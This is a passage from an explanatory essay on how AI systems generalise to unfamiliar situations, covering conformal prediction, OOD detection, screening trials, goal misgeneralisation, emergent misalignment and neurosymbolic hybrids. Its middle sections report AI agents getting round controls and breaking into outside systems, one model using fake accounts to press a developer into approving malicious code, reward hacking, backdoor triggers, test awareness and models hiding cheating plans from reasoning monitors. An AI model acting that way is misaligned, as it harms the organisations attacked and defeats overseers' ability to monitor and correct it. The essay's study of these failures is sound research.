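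The proof assumes only that the 99 old digits and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new digit's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The proof works for any model, although a bad model will produce long lists.

Customers with different handwriting break that assumption. Their digits will tend to have higher scores than the old ones, so the right value will be missing from the list more than 10% of the time. Reweighting the old examples can correct for a pure covariate shift, but the guarantee holds only if statisticians know how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed.

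The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If a rare group makes up 5% of patients, a medical system could list the right diagnosis for 94% of the others and only 14% of that group, and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that 90% of the one-item lists are right, although people are most likely to act on those without checking.

### Can a system learn to spot the unfamiliar?

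Instead of relying on the model's confidence, a system could use a separate detector to flag unfamiliar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which extends a 2022 result, examines when such a detector can be learned. The detector trains only on familiar classes, then must classify familiar inputs correctly and flag those from unknown classes. The problem is learnable if, given enough training data, some method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result, whatever the unknown classes are. The paper gives a condition that every learnable case must satisfy, and proves that the problem is not learnable in several settings.

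One obstacle is overlap, since some of the new customers' 1s may look exactly like the old customers' 7s. The bank should accept every clear 7 if no such customers ever arrive, but send some clear 7s to the clerk if many do. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which policy is right, as with the hospital that trained its model only on adults.

Detectors may still be useful despite the impossibility theorems. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for some existing methods. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the standard from uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every problem in a class, to non-uniform learnability, where the amount can differ between problems.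 Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker standard.

That is encouraging for researchers but less useful to a hospital that has to decide today whether its detector has been trained on enough data. If the amount needed depends on features of the problem that the hospital doesn't know, it can't tell when it has enough. Detectors are easier to trust when developers can roughly predict the kinds of unfamiliar input to expect, such as snow or a new scanner, because they can then collect examples and measure how many the detector misses.

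### Having a person decide

If every answer is checked, it matters less whether the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify answers automatically. In other fields, people usually do the checking, and the strongest evidence that this can work comes from breast screening.

In January 2026, *The Lancet* published Gommers and colleagues' randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's scans, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

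Radiologists using the software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, the software had cut the number of readings they had to do by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

The trial measured how the software and radiologists performed together, so nobody had to establish how well the software generalises. The task also suits this approach because every input is the same kind of picture, the question never changes, and a radiologist has time to look before anyone acts. The software's scores decided which scans only one radiologist would read, but that radiologist could still catch the software's mistakes.

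Even this trial leaves open a question about rare outcomes. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. And the results apply to the software version, scanners and population in the trial. A clinic in another country that buys the next version would be assuming that the differences don't matter, much as Waymo does after an update.

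People can't check a robotaxi's decisions in this way, because the car often has less than a second to act and Waymo provides over half a million rides a week. Waymo's cars can instead request information from a remote worker when a scene is confusing, which is why Reimer told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" but not autonomous. Remote help is useful only if the car detects that it needs help, which it may not do if it fails to recognise a construction zone.

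### Agents whose conditions nobody can list

A general-purpose AI agent has no obvious counterpart to Waymo's map. If an agent handles a small firm's email, bookings and accounts, nobody can list in advance the messages it will receive. The owner can still limit its actions, for example by letting it draft payments but not send them, or work only on copies of files. These limits reduce the harm the agent can do in any situation, familiar or not. They also make it less useful, and they don't prevent all harm, since an agent that is only allowed to answer customers can still promise one of them the wrong price.

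Getting an email agent to abstain when it should is harder than getting a cheque reader to do so. Nearly every email is new in its wording, so a detector that flagged anything new would send nearly all of them to the owner. The agent has to recognise the differences that matter, such as a supplier's changed bank details in an otherwise routine message. That takes much of the same understanding as handling the message correctly.

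The 3/n rule limits what testing can show. If the agent completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious mistake, its failure rate on that mix of tasks is probably below 0.1%. A provider handling 10,000 such tasks a day could still face ten serious mistakes daily. If only 30 of the test tasks involved tax, the upper bound on the failure rate for tax work alone is 10%. The test gives no bound for a customer in another trade with a different mix of tasks.

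Human review works when it is much quicker than doing the job. If an agent makes a mistake in 2% of tasks and its owner catches 90% of those mistakes, only 0.2% of tasks are left with an undetected mistake. But an agent that does a week's work in an hour may leave its owner with a day of reading, and people who rarely find a mistake tend to look less carefully. The owner may also be worse at catching unusual mistakes than ordinary ones.

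These methods can therefore make a general-purpose agent trustworthy for one use at a time. After enough tests, the firm could reasonably let it match invoices to payments, with a spending limit and a monthly audit. Each new use would need its own evidence, and somebody would have to notice when a familiar use had turned into a new one.

Employers hiring a new accountant check a few references. They rely on long experience that someone who handles ordinary invoices sensibly will usually handle an odd one sensibly too, if only by asking about it, and will still be trying to do the job. Waymo's cars have an excellent record on ordinary streets but still drove between the cones, so a good record on routine work is weaker evidence about odd cases for a machine than for a person. To trust an agent with tasks nobody has listed, users would need evidence that it generalises at least well enough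 to recognise when it should stop.

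## Do a model's goals and safeguards carry over to new situations?

In a new situation, an AI system can fail by losing competence, or it can stay competent but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Similarly, a loyal accountant who misreads an odd invoice makes a mistake that a colleague may notice, but a disloyal one who understands it perfectly may use that knowledge to divert the payment.

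### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Software generates endless new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

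In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The agent became good at completing these levels. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

The training reward could not have prevented this. Write R for the intended reward, which the agent gets for reaching the coin, and R′ for an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels these always happened together, so for every attempt τ,

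R(τ) = R′(τ)

Reinforcement learning changes a network only in response to the rewards it receives, so rewarding R′ instead of R would have produced the same agent. A million more levels of the same kind would not have helped. As in Marcus's copying experiment, the network learned the rule that people didn't want, probably because "go right" is easier to learn than "find the coin".

Saying that the agent has a "goal" can sound like a claim about its inner life. The definition that Langosco and colleagues give avoids this by comparing two explanations of what the agent did. One is that it was pursuing some reward, and the other is that it was following a fixed set of responses with no goal. The probability of the behaviour τ under the first explanation is

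p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is how plausible each possible goal R was beforehand. A similar sum over goalless policies gives p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average higher than p_device. An agent that jumps on the spot until time runs out is probably better explained as a device. One that avoids every enemy on its way past the coin is better explained by a goal.

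The same reasoning shows which evidence can distinguish two goals. The odds that the agent is pursuing R instead of R′ are the earlier odds multiplied by p(τ | R) / p(τ | R′). In the training levels, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many the agent completes. A single level in which the agent runs past a coin within easy reach can change the odds a lot.

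A success rate can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The paper suggests that the 3.63-percentage-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### How much variety a goal needs

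A little variety in training was enough to correct the goal in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the training coins could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. The intended goal carried over to positions well outside that range, and the agent went after coins throughout the level.

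Other games needed more variety in training. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless.

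Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but a person who had seen only yellow lines might do the same.

All of these remedies depend on someone noticing which features always occurred together. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but harder in an office, where pleasing the manager and doing good work may go together in nearly every training example, along with many other pairs that nobody has thought to separate. *CoinRun* tests a method that relies less on foresight, in which the agent keeps learning in the new levels without receiving rewards there. In one situation where the standard agent got stuck, this agent went back for the coin. The method still requires access to the new situations before anyone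 relies on the agent in them.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Developers also can't always foresee which of a language model's behaviours will change when they train it further after pretraining. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice or saying that AI should enslave people, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of non-coding questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

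The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The second control shows that insecure code alone did not cause the change, which depended on the assistant in the examples deceiving someone who had asked for ordinary help.

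One explanation, argued in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes another, in which pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character and later training selects one of them as the assistant. A character who secretly sabotages a customer's program is likely to be unpleasant in other ways, so training that makes the sabotage more likely also brings out those other traits. The two explanations are compatible, since narrow fine-tuning may erode the original assistant character.

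*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that after harmful fine-tuning, models gave more malicious answers to questions closer to the training prompts. The researchers measured closeness before the fine-tuning, by comparing the model's internal activity on each test question with its average activity on the training prompts. The relation held in all twelve settings they tested. It was almost absent before fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.067), so the nearby questions were not simply ones that invite bad answers from any model.

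So a developer who has the model and the training data can estimate where harm is most likely to spread. This is only partial evidence against the claim that failures are unpredictable, because the developer must first suspect that the data are harmful. The original result surprised people because the code did not look like something that would teach a model bad character.

Something similar can happen by accident. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes discover reward hacks, ways to earn the reward without doing the task, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to reward hack began to misbehave in other ways at about the same time, including by trying to sabotage safety research.

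### Good conduct can spread too

If training can select a bad character from a few thousand examples, it should also be able to select a good one. The teaching control suggests this, since an innocent reason for the insecure code kept its effects from spreading. Researchers apply the same idea in a remedy called inoculation. During training, they tell the model in the prompt that exploiting the test is acceptable in this exercise, so that it doesn't learn to cheat in general. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* cites evidence that this reduces misalignment from reward hacking.

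Corrective training can also have broad effects. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) had models rate how harmful they were. The average rating was 0.04 before any harmful training, 0.38 after training on bad code, and 0.67 after training on bad answers to trivia questions. Corrective training lowered the last two averages to 0.22 and 0.15, respectively. The ratings covered general qualities such as being aligned or misaligned, so both the harmful and the corrective training changed more than the models' answers about code or trivia. But the ratings stayed above their original level, and a model's description of itself is weaker evidence than its behavior.

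Other work aims to teach the reasons for good behaviour along with the behaviour. A model that has learned why it should refuse certain requests may be able to work out how to handle a new kind of request, which a model that has only learned to refuse has no obvious way to do. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* cites studies that took this approach in 2026, as well as earlier training that improved behaviour in out-of-distribution safety scenarios. The coin experiments also support the optimists, because the agent learned to find coins in places where it had never practised. On this evidence, good conduct can carry over to new situations as well as bad, depending on the pattern the model learns from its training examples as a whole.

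Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the present methods are useful but fragile. He describes two in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Developers can reward a model during reinforcement learning for following a written set of principles, which works well in the average case but depends on how many situations the training covers. They can also draw on good examples in the pretraining data, but intensive training towards difficult objectives can then teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves the objective.

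### Safeguards that held and safeguards that failed

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests got round their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Pachocki observes that the agents kept to the limit against manipulating people into helping them, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. According to the newsletter Turing Post, the agents discussed whether their actions were unauthorised and continued because they believed it would help them succeed.

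Anthropic's models have done similar things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

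Four other incidents are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They then broke into outside organisations' systems. A model that believed its instructions may have had an acceptable goal and been wrong about where it was. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents came from the configuration error and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that letter, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

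Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as those four. The first stage of the search found signs of possible internet access in only 9.2 million of them. In the rest, Claude probably had no opportunity to do the same thing, so four in 481 million isn't a failure rate. Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 give a much higher rate, but they come from one unusual exercise with safeguards off. Neither figure measures how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

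### Why a safety test is itself out of distribution

Developers measure a model's behaviour in tests and then rely on it once the model is deployed to real users. *the perilous state of frontier ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that tests take place in prepared environments, whereas real users can bring any task and some attack the system. As with Waymo's miles, a clean test record is evidence only about cases similar to those tested.

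The problem is worse if a model can tell that it is being tested. The test then has a feature that deployment lacks, much as the training levels in CoinRun had a coin beside the wall. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would act the same in every test it recognised as one that behaves well everywhere, so passing those tests doesn't show which kind a model is. Betley and colleagues produced a simple version of this by training a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found very little wrong.

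Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion a of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in a proportion b otherwise. If it recognises a share q of the test cases, the measured rate is

q · a + (1 − q) · b

Suppose a, the rate when the model recognises a test, is 0.1%, and b, the rate when it doesn't, is 2%. A model that recognises 40% of the tests has a measured rate of about 1.2%. If its successor recognises 95%, the measured rate falls about sixfold, to 0.2%, although its rate in real use may still be 2%.

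Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects its models' choices. Investigators examined the models' internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

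A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may attack a network because it thinks nothing there is real. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of exercise, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the improvement might disappear in deployment.

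Training can also undermine the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the published alignment tests. This is a form of contamination, but fresh tests help less here than they do with other contaminated tests, because a developer can't safely give a model a real opportunity to do serious harm.

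One alternative is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI has relied on this and has tried not to reward or penalise the reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything. *Turing Post* describes OpenAI experiments from 2025 in which researchers penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. With enough training, the models learned to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. Pachocki now says OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less, partly because models can do more without writing anything down and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

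### Safe because of what it can't do

Anthropic makes its own case for safety in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses two kinds of hidden misalignment separately. A model with pervasive misalignment has bad aims almost everywhere, while one with context-dependent misalignment has them only in certain situations. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely and expects little harm from the context-dependent kind. But it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

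METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already raised the first of these worries in a March review of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. It warned that the model's awareness of tests might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker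 than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That makes the criticism more credible, although reviewers who see only a company's own account can miss problems that the company missed.

Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm from today's model, but the next model may not be so limited. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023. Suppose a new model is half as likely as its predecessor to pursue a wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, but can do ten times as much damage when it does. The expected damage is five times as high, even though alignment has improved. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly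 better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

### What better generalisation would change

Solving OOD generalisation for ability alone would therefore prevent accidents caused by incompetence, but could make a model with the wrong goal more dangerous. A robotaxi that understood floods and traffic cones would have fewer accidents. But Langosco and colleagues point out that incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. The CoinRun agent only used its skill to reach a wall, but an agent that controls a firm's accounts could do far more damage, and it would be harder to stop the better it coped with unfamiliar obstacles.

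The two abilities may improve together, since a system that generalises well should also be better at working out what people meant. Sutskever suggested that unreliable generalisation may explain both problems. This is plausible when the failure is a misunderstanding, as it may have been when Claude had wrong information about where it was. It is a weaker explanation for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had considered that their actions might be unauthorised, and for the models trained on insecure code, which rated themselves as more harmful. These systems seem to have had much of the relevant understanding, but it did not control what they did.

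So Marcus's second premise should add that a trustworthy system must recognise acceptable behaviour in unfamiliar situations and be disposed to choose it, and that its users need evidence of both. AGI has no such requirement, since a system could match people's abilities and still pursue the wrong goals in new situations.

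## Do symbolic components and hybrid systems fix it?

Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic components, which apply explicit rules to symbols. A pocket calculator, for example, follows programmed rules for addition instead of learning from examples, so it adds numbers it has never received before as reliably as it adds 2 and 2. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system uses symbolic components wherever a problem has rules and neural networks for everything else, such as recognising what is in a picture.

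### Why a rule works on inputs nobody has tried

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) explains the calculator's reliability with four ideas from programming. A variable, such as x, is a placeholder. An instance is a particular value, such as 3. A binding connects the two, so that x currently equals 3. An operation, such as adding 2, applies to whatever value x has. A programmer who writes y = x + 2 has defined the answer for every number, including numbers nobody will ever type in.

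The copying task that Marcus's network failed in 1998 is trivial for a symbolic program. The instruction "for every position, output the digit you find there" applies to the last digit just as it does to the others, so the program copies the last digit correctly even though it was 0 in every earlier example.

This reliability has two limits. The rule covers only the kind of input its author had in mind, so y = x + 2 is useless for a photograph of two apples. Somebody also has to find the right rule. Marcus accepts that operations over variables don't explain learning, which is why he wants hybrids instead of purely symbolic systems.

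### Marcus's four-part programme

Marcus's 2020 paper sets out four things that he thinks robust AI needs:

- A hybrid architecture that combines learning from large amounts of data with operations over variables.
- A large store of abstract knowledge, much of it about causes. One example is that if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's shape and whatever the drink. The system would learn most of this knowledge but start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality.
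- Reasoning that derives new facts from general ones. A system that knows all humans are mortal doesn't have to memorise that Plato was.
- Cognitive models, which are records of a particular situation that the system updates as things change. Someone who hears that a shelf holds two books, and that a friend has added another, now pictures three.

Marcus used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to illustrate the lack of a cognitive model. When prompted with a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and a question about where they were, it output "at my mom's house".

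The best-known attempt to supply the knowledge by hand is CYC, which Doug Lenat launched in 1984 and which has taken thousands of person-years. CYC can draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* know and intend, but only after people have translated the plot into formal logic. Marcus admitted that most people who know CYC consider it a failure, and he knew of no system that could learn such general principles for itself.

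He concludes that hybrids are necessary for robust AI but not sufficient. He considers them necessary mainly because operations over variables were the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably. That argument relied on the lack of an alternative, and later work has weakened it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers can learn to apply some abstract relations to new symbols, although this is a long way from handling everyday knowledge reliably.

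### Teaching a network through a rule

Researchers combine networks and rules in different ways. In joint training, they use the rules to help work out what the network should have answered. With tool use, a language model writes something, such as a calculation or a step in a proof, and passes it to a separate program.

The standard example of joint training is DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018. The system receives pictures of two handwritten digits and their sum. Nobody tells it what the individual digits are. Suppose the sum is 3:

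1. A neural network reads each picture and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9.
2. The symbolic component lists the pairs that add up to 3, which are 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0.
3. It calculates the probability of each pair and adds them up.
4. Training adjusts the network to make this total larger.

In symbols, the total for a sum s is

P(s) = Σ_(a+b=s) p₁(a) · p₂(b)

where p₁(a) is the probability that the first picture shows the digit a, and p₂(b) is the probability that the second shows b.

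Suppose the network gives the first picture a 60% chance of being a 1, 30% of being a 2 and 10% of being a 7. For the second picture it gives 50% to 2, 40% to 1 and 10% to 7. The pair 1 + 2 then has a probability of 0.30 and 2 + 1 has 0.12, so the probability that the digits add up to 3 is 0.42. Since 1 + 2 accounts for 71% of that total, training pushes the first picture's chance of being a 1 from 60% towards 71%. It pushes the chance of a 7 towards zero, because no digit added to 7 gives 3.

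One sum doesn't show which picture is the 1, but the same network reads thousands of pictures in different pairs. Some sums can also be made from only one pair of digits, since 0 must be 0 + 0 and 18 must be 9 + 9. Once the network can read digits, a rule for carrying lets the system add numbers of any length without more training.

DeepProbLog needs people to supply the rules of addition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces NToC, which learns the rules as well. It starts with a rule that permits every answer, then repeatedly removes combinations that the training examples make unlikely. Between removals, it uses the remaining rules to improve the network.

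### Longer sums and taller towers

Liu, Xu and colleagues trained their models on three-digit numbers and tested them on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of sums each model got completely right. The last column uses handwriting from the training set, so only the length is new.

| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | 20 digits, familiar handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | 81.6 | 61.1 | 35.1 | 60.7 |
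| DNC (neural network with a separate memory) | 87.6 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 73.3 |
| DeepProbLog (given the rules) | 89.7 | 80.9 | timed out | timed out |
| NToC (learns the rules) | 91.2 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 91.9 |

NToC's scores fall as the numbers get longer, probably because it misreads digits and not because its rule is wrong. Adding two 20-digit numbers means reading 40 pictures. A system with perfect rules that misread 0.93% of pictures would get 91% of sums right with 5-digit numbers, 83% with 10-digit numbers and 69% with 20-digit numbers, almost exactly what NToC scored. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that most of its errors came from misread digits.

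The same calculation makes the comparison with neural networks less dramatic. The DNC's scores fit a steady error rate of about 1.4% per picture, so it did not collapse on long numbers either. The hybrid made fewer mistakes per step, but people had arranged for every model to receive the digits one column at a time, starting from the right. That arrangement built in the idea that made longer sums possible, which is that addition repeats the same step.

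Another hybrid learned to judge whether a row of handwritten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. According to *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022), it trained on four-digit rows and judged 98.7% of 20-digit rows correctly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested whether systems could predict the best next moves in the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that reasoning models failed in Apple's 2025 study. After training with five disks, NToC got 86% of the sequences right with seven or nine disks, compared with 79% for the LSTM and 67% for the DNC. NToC's rules depended only on which of the top disks was larger, and that comparison is the same however tall the tower is. But a nine-disk puzzle takes 511 moves, so a system with this success rate on short sequences would almost never finish one.

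An older system did better by learning a program that calls itself. To move a tower of n disks, the program moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) reports that one trained agent solved every test puzzle with 2, 5, 10 and 12 disks.

### A robot that plans its moves

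In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a hybrid system with π0 on a simulated robot-arm version of the Tower of Hanoi, with numbered blocks for disks and three marked areas for pegs. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a whole puzzle. People labelled the steps, and a program then worked out when each action is possible and what it changes. A planner used these rules to find a sequence of actions, while small neural networks located the blocks and moved the arm. The researchers trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block puzzles. They gave a second version of π0 a correct plan, one step at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

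| Task | Hybrid | π0 | π0 with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99 | 87 | 59.6 |
| Three blocks | 95 | 34 | 0 |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78 | 0 | 0 |

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, saw this as an extension of Apple's study, with models working well on small puzzles and breaking down on larger ones. The three-block results don't fit, because π0 failed about two thirds of these smallest puzzles. These failures also don't show that π0 couldn't plan, because three blocks take seven moves, and a robot that completes each move 87% of the time would finish about 38% of puzzles even with a perfect plan. Duggan and colleagues blame most of the failures on poor execution, such as repeatedly missing a block.

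The four-block results are better evidence of a failure to generalise. At a success rate of 87% per move, π0 should have finished about 12% of the 15-move puzzles, but it finished none. Both versions seemed to repeat the three-block routine, carrying the first block towards the right-hand area when it belonged in the middle. One did this even though it received the correct instruction.

The hybrid's success on four blocks is impressive for a system that had never seen a complete puzzle, but the hybrid had advantages that a household robot wouldn't. Its object detector was trained for these blocks, and the user specified the starting position and the goal in symbols. The comparison therefore supports using hybrids for jobs with known objects and fixed rules, such as factory assembly, but it is much weaker evidence that they would work in a kitchen.

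### Searching for rules

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built AlexNot without neural networks to see how much a purely symbolic system could do. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, where each task is to find the hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, given a few example pairs. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. It changes promising programs and keeps the better ones, with help from built-in pattern detectors.

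AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public tasks for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger call this comparable to the three best scores in the 2025 competition, which ARC Prize lists as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. But those scores came from private tasks, while AlexNot's developers could study the public tasks as they built it.

AlexNot scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard when combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. NVIDIA reports that its team scored 27.64% on the 2025 leaderboard. If the two leaderboards used the same tasks, the symbolic search may have added about four points by solving some puzzles that the neural system missed. But AlexNot alone fails nearly seven tasks in eight, and its developers say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

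### Proposing and checking

In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements, the neural network and the symbolic component have separate jobs. The network suggests steps, and Lean, the proof checker behind this year's mathematical results, decides whether they are valid. A simple version of the cycle, for the statement that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, goes like this:

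1. The network reads the statement and suggests writing a as 2m and b as 2n.
2. Lean accepts the step and returns what is left to prove, namely that 2m + 2n is even.
3. The network suggests rewriting this as 2(m + n). Lean confirms that nothing is left to prove.
4. If a suggestion is invalid, Lean rejects it, and the system tries another branch.
5. Training makes the steps that led to finished proofs more likely next time.

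For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants and trains on them before returning to the original. It therefore handles unfamiliar problems partly by bringing its training data closer to them.

If the network never suggests the right steps, the system fails safely by finding no proof. Few other tasks have a checker like Lean. A program can confirm that a contract contains a termination clause, but not that the clause is in the client's interest.

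### A ceiling on what a model can store

Language models now call on many other tools, including search engines and calculators. Wang and colleagues, who defined OOD separately for each stage of training, argue that this is the only way to deal with some unfamiliar inputs. Their argument starts from the inputs that a model could handle after any practical adjustment to its parameters:

R_ε(Θ) = {x : some θ′ in Θ has an expected loss of at most ε on x}

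Here Θ is the set of parameter values that developers could feasibly reach, and ε is the largest acceptable error. Wang and colleagues call the edge of this set the parameter coverage ceiling. They place two kinds of input beyond it. One is any question whose answer was in neither the training data nor the new inputs, such as a question about yesterday's news or a private file. The other is any task that needs more exact calculation than a network can manage, such as multiplying very long numbers.

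With tools, a model can also handle inputs for which some sequence of searches, calculations or requests for help produces a good enough answer. The set of inputs it can handle therefore can't shrink, and it grows whenever a tool supplies something the model lacks. Wang and colleagues describe this as "tautological by design", so the argument depends on whether anything really lies beyond the ceiling.

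A model certainly needs an external source for facts it never received. The case that it needs an external tool for exact calculation is weaker, because that case relies largely on experiments with older models and on a definition of "feasible" that Wang and colleagues deliberately leave loose. In practice, a calculator uses so little compute that it hardly matters whether a network could learn to do without one.

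Access to tools isn't enough for a system to count as "agentic" in their sense. It needs four properties:

- Perception: it works out whether an input is unfamiliar, and in what way.
- Strategy selection: it chooses between at least two responses, one of which changes the model and one of which doesn't.
- External action: at least one response uses something outside the model, such as a document, a calculator or a person.
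- Verification with feedback: it checks its answer and tries again if the check fails.

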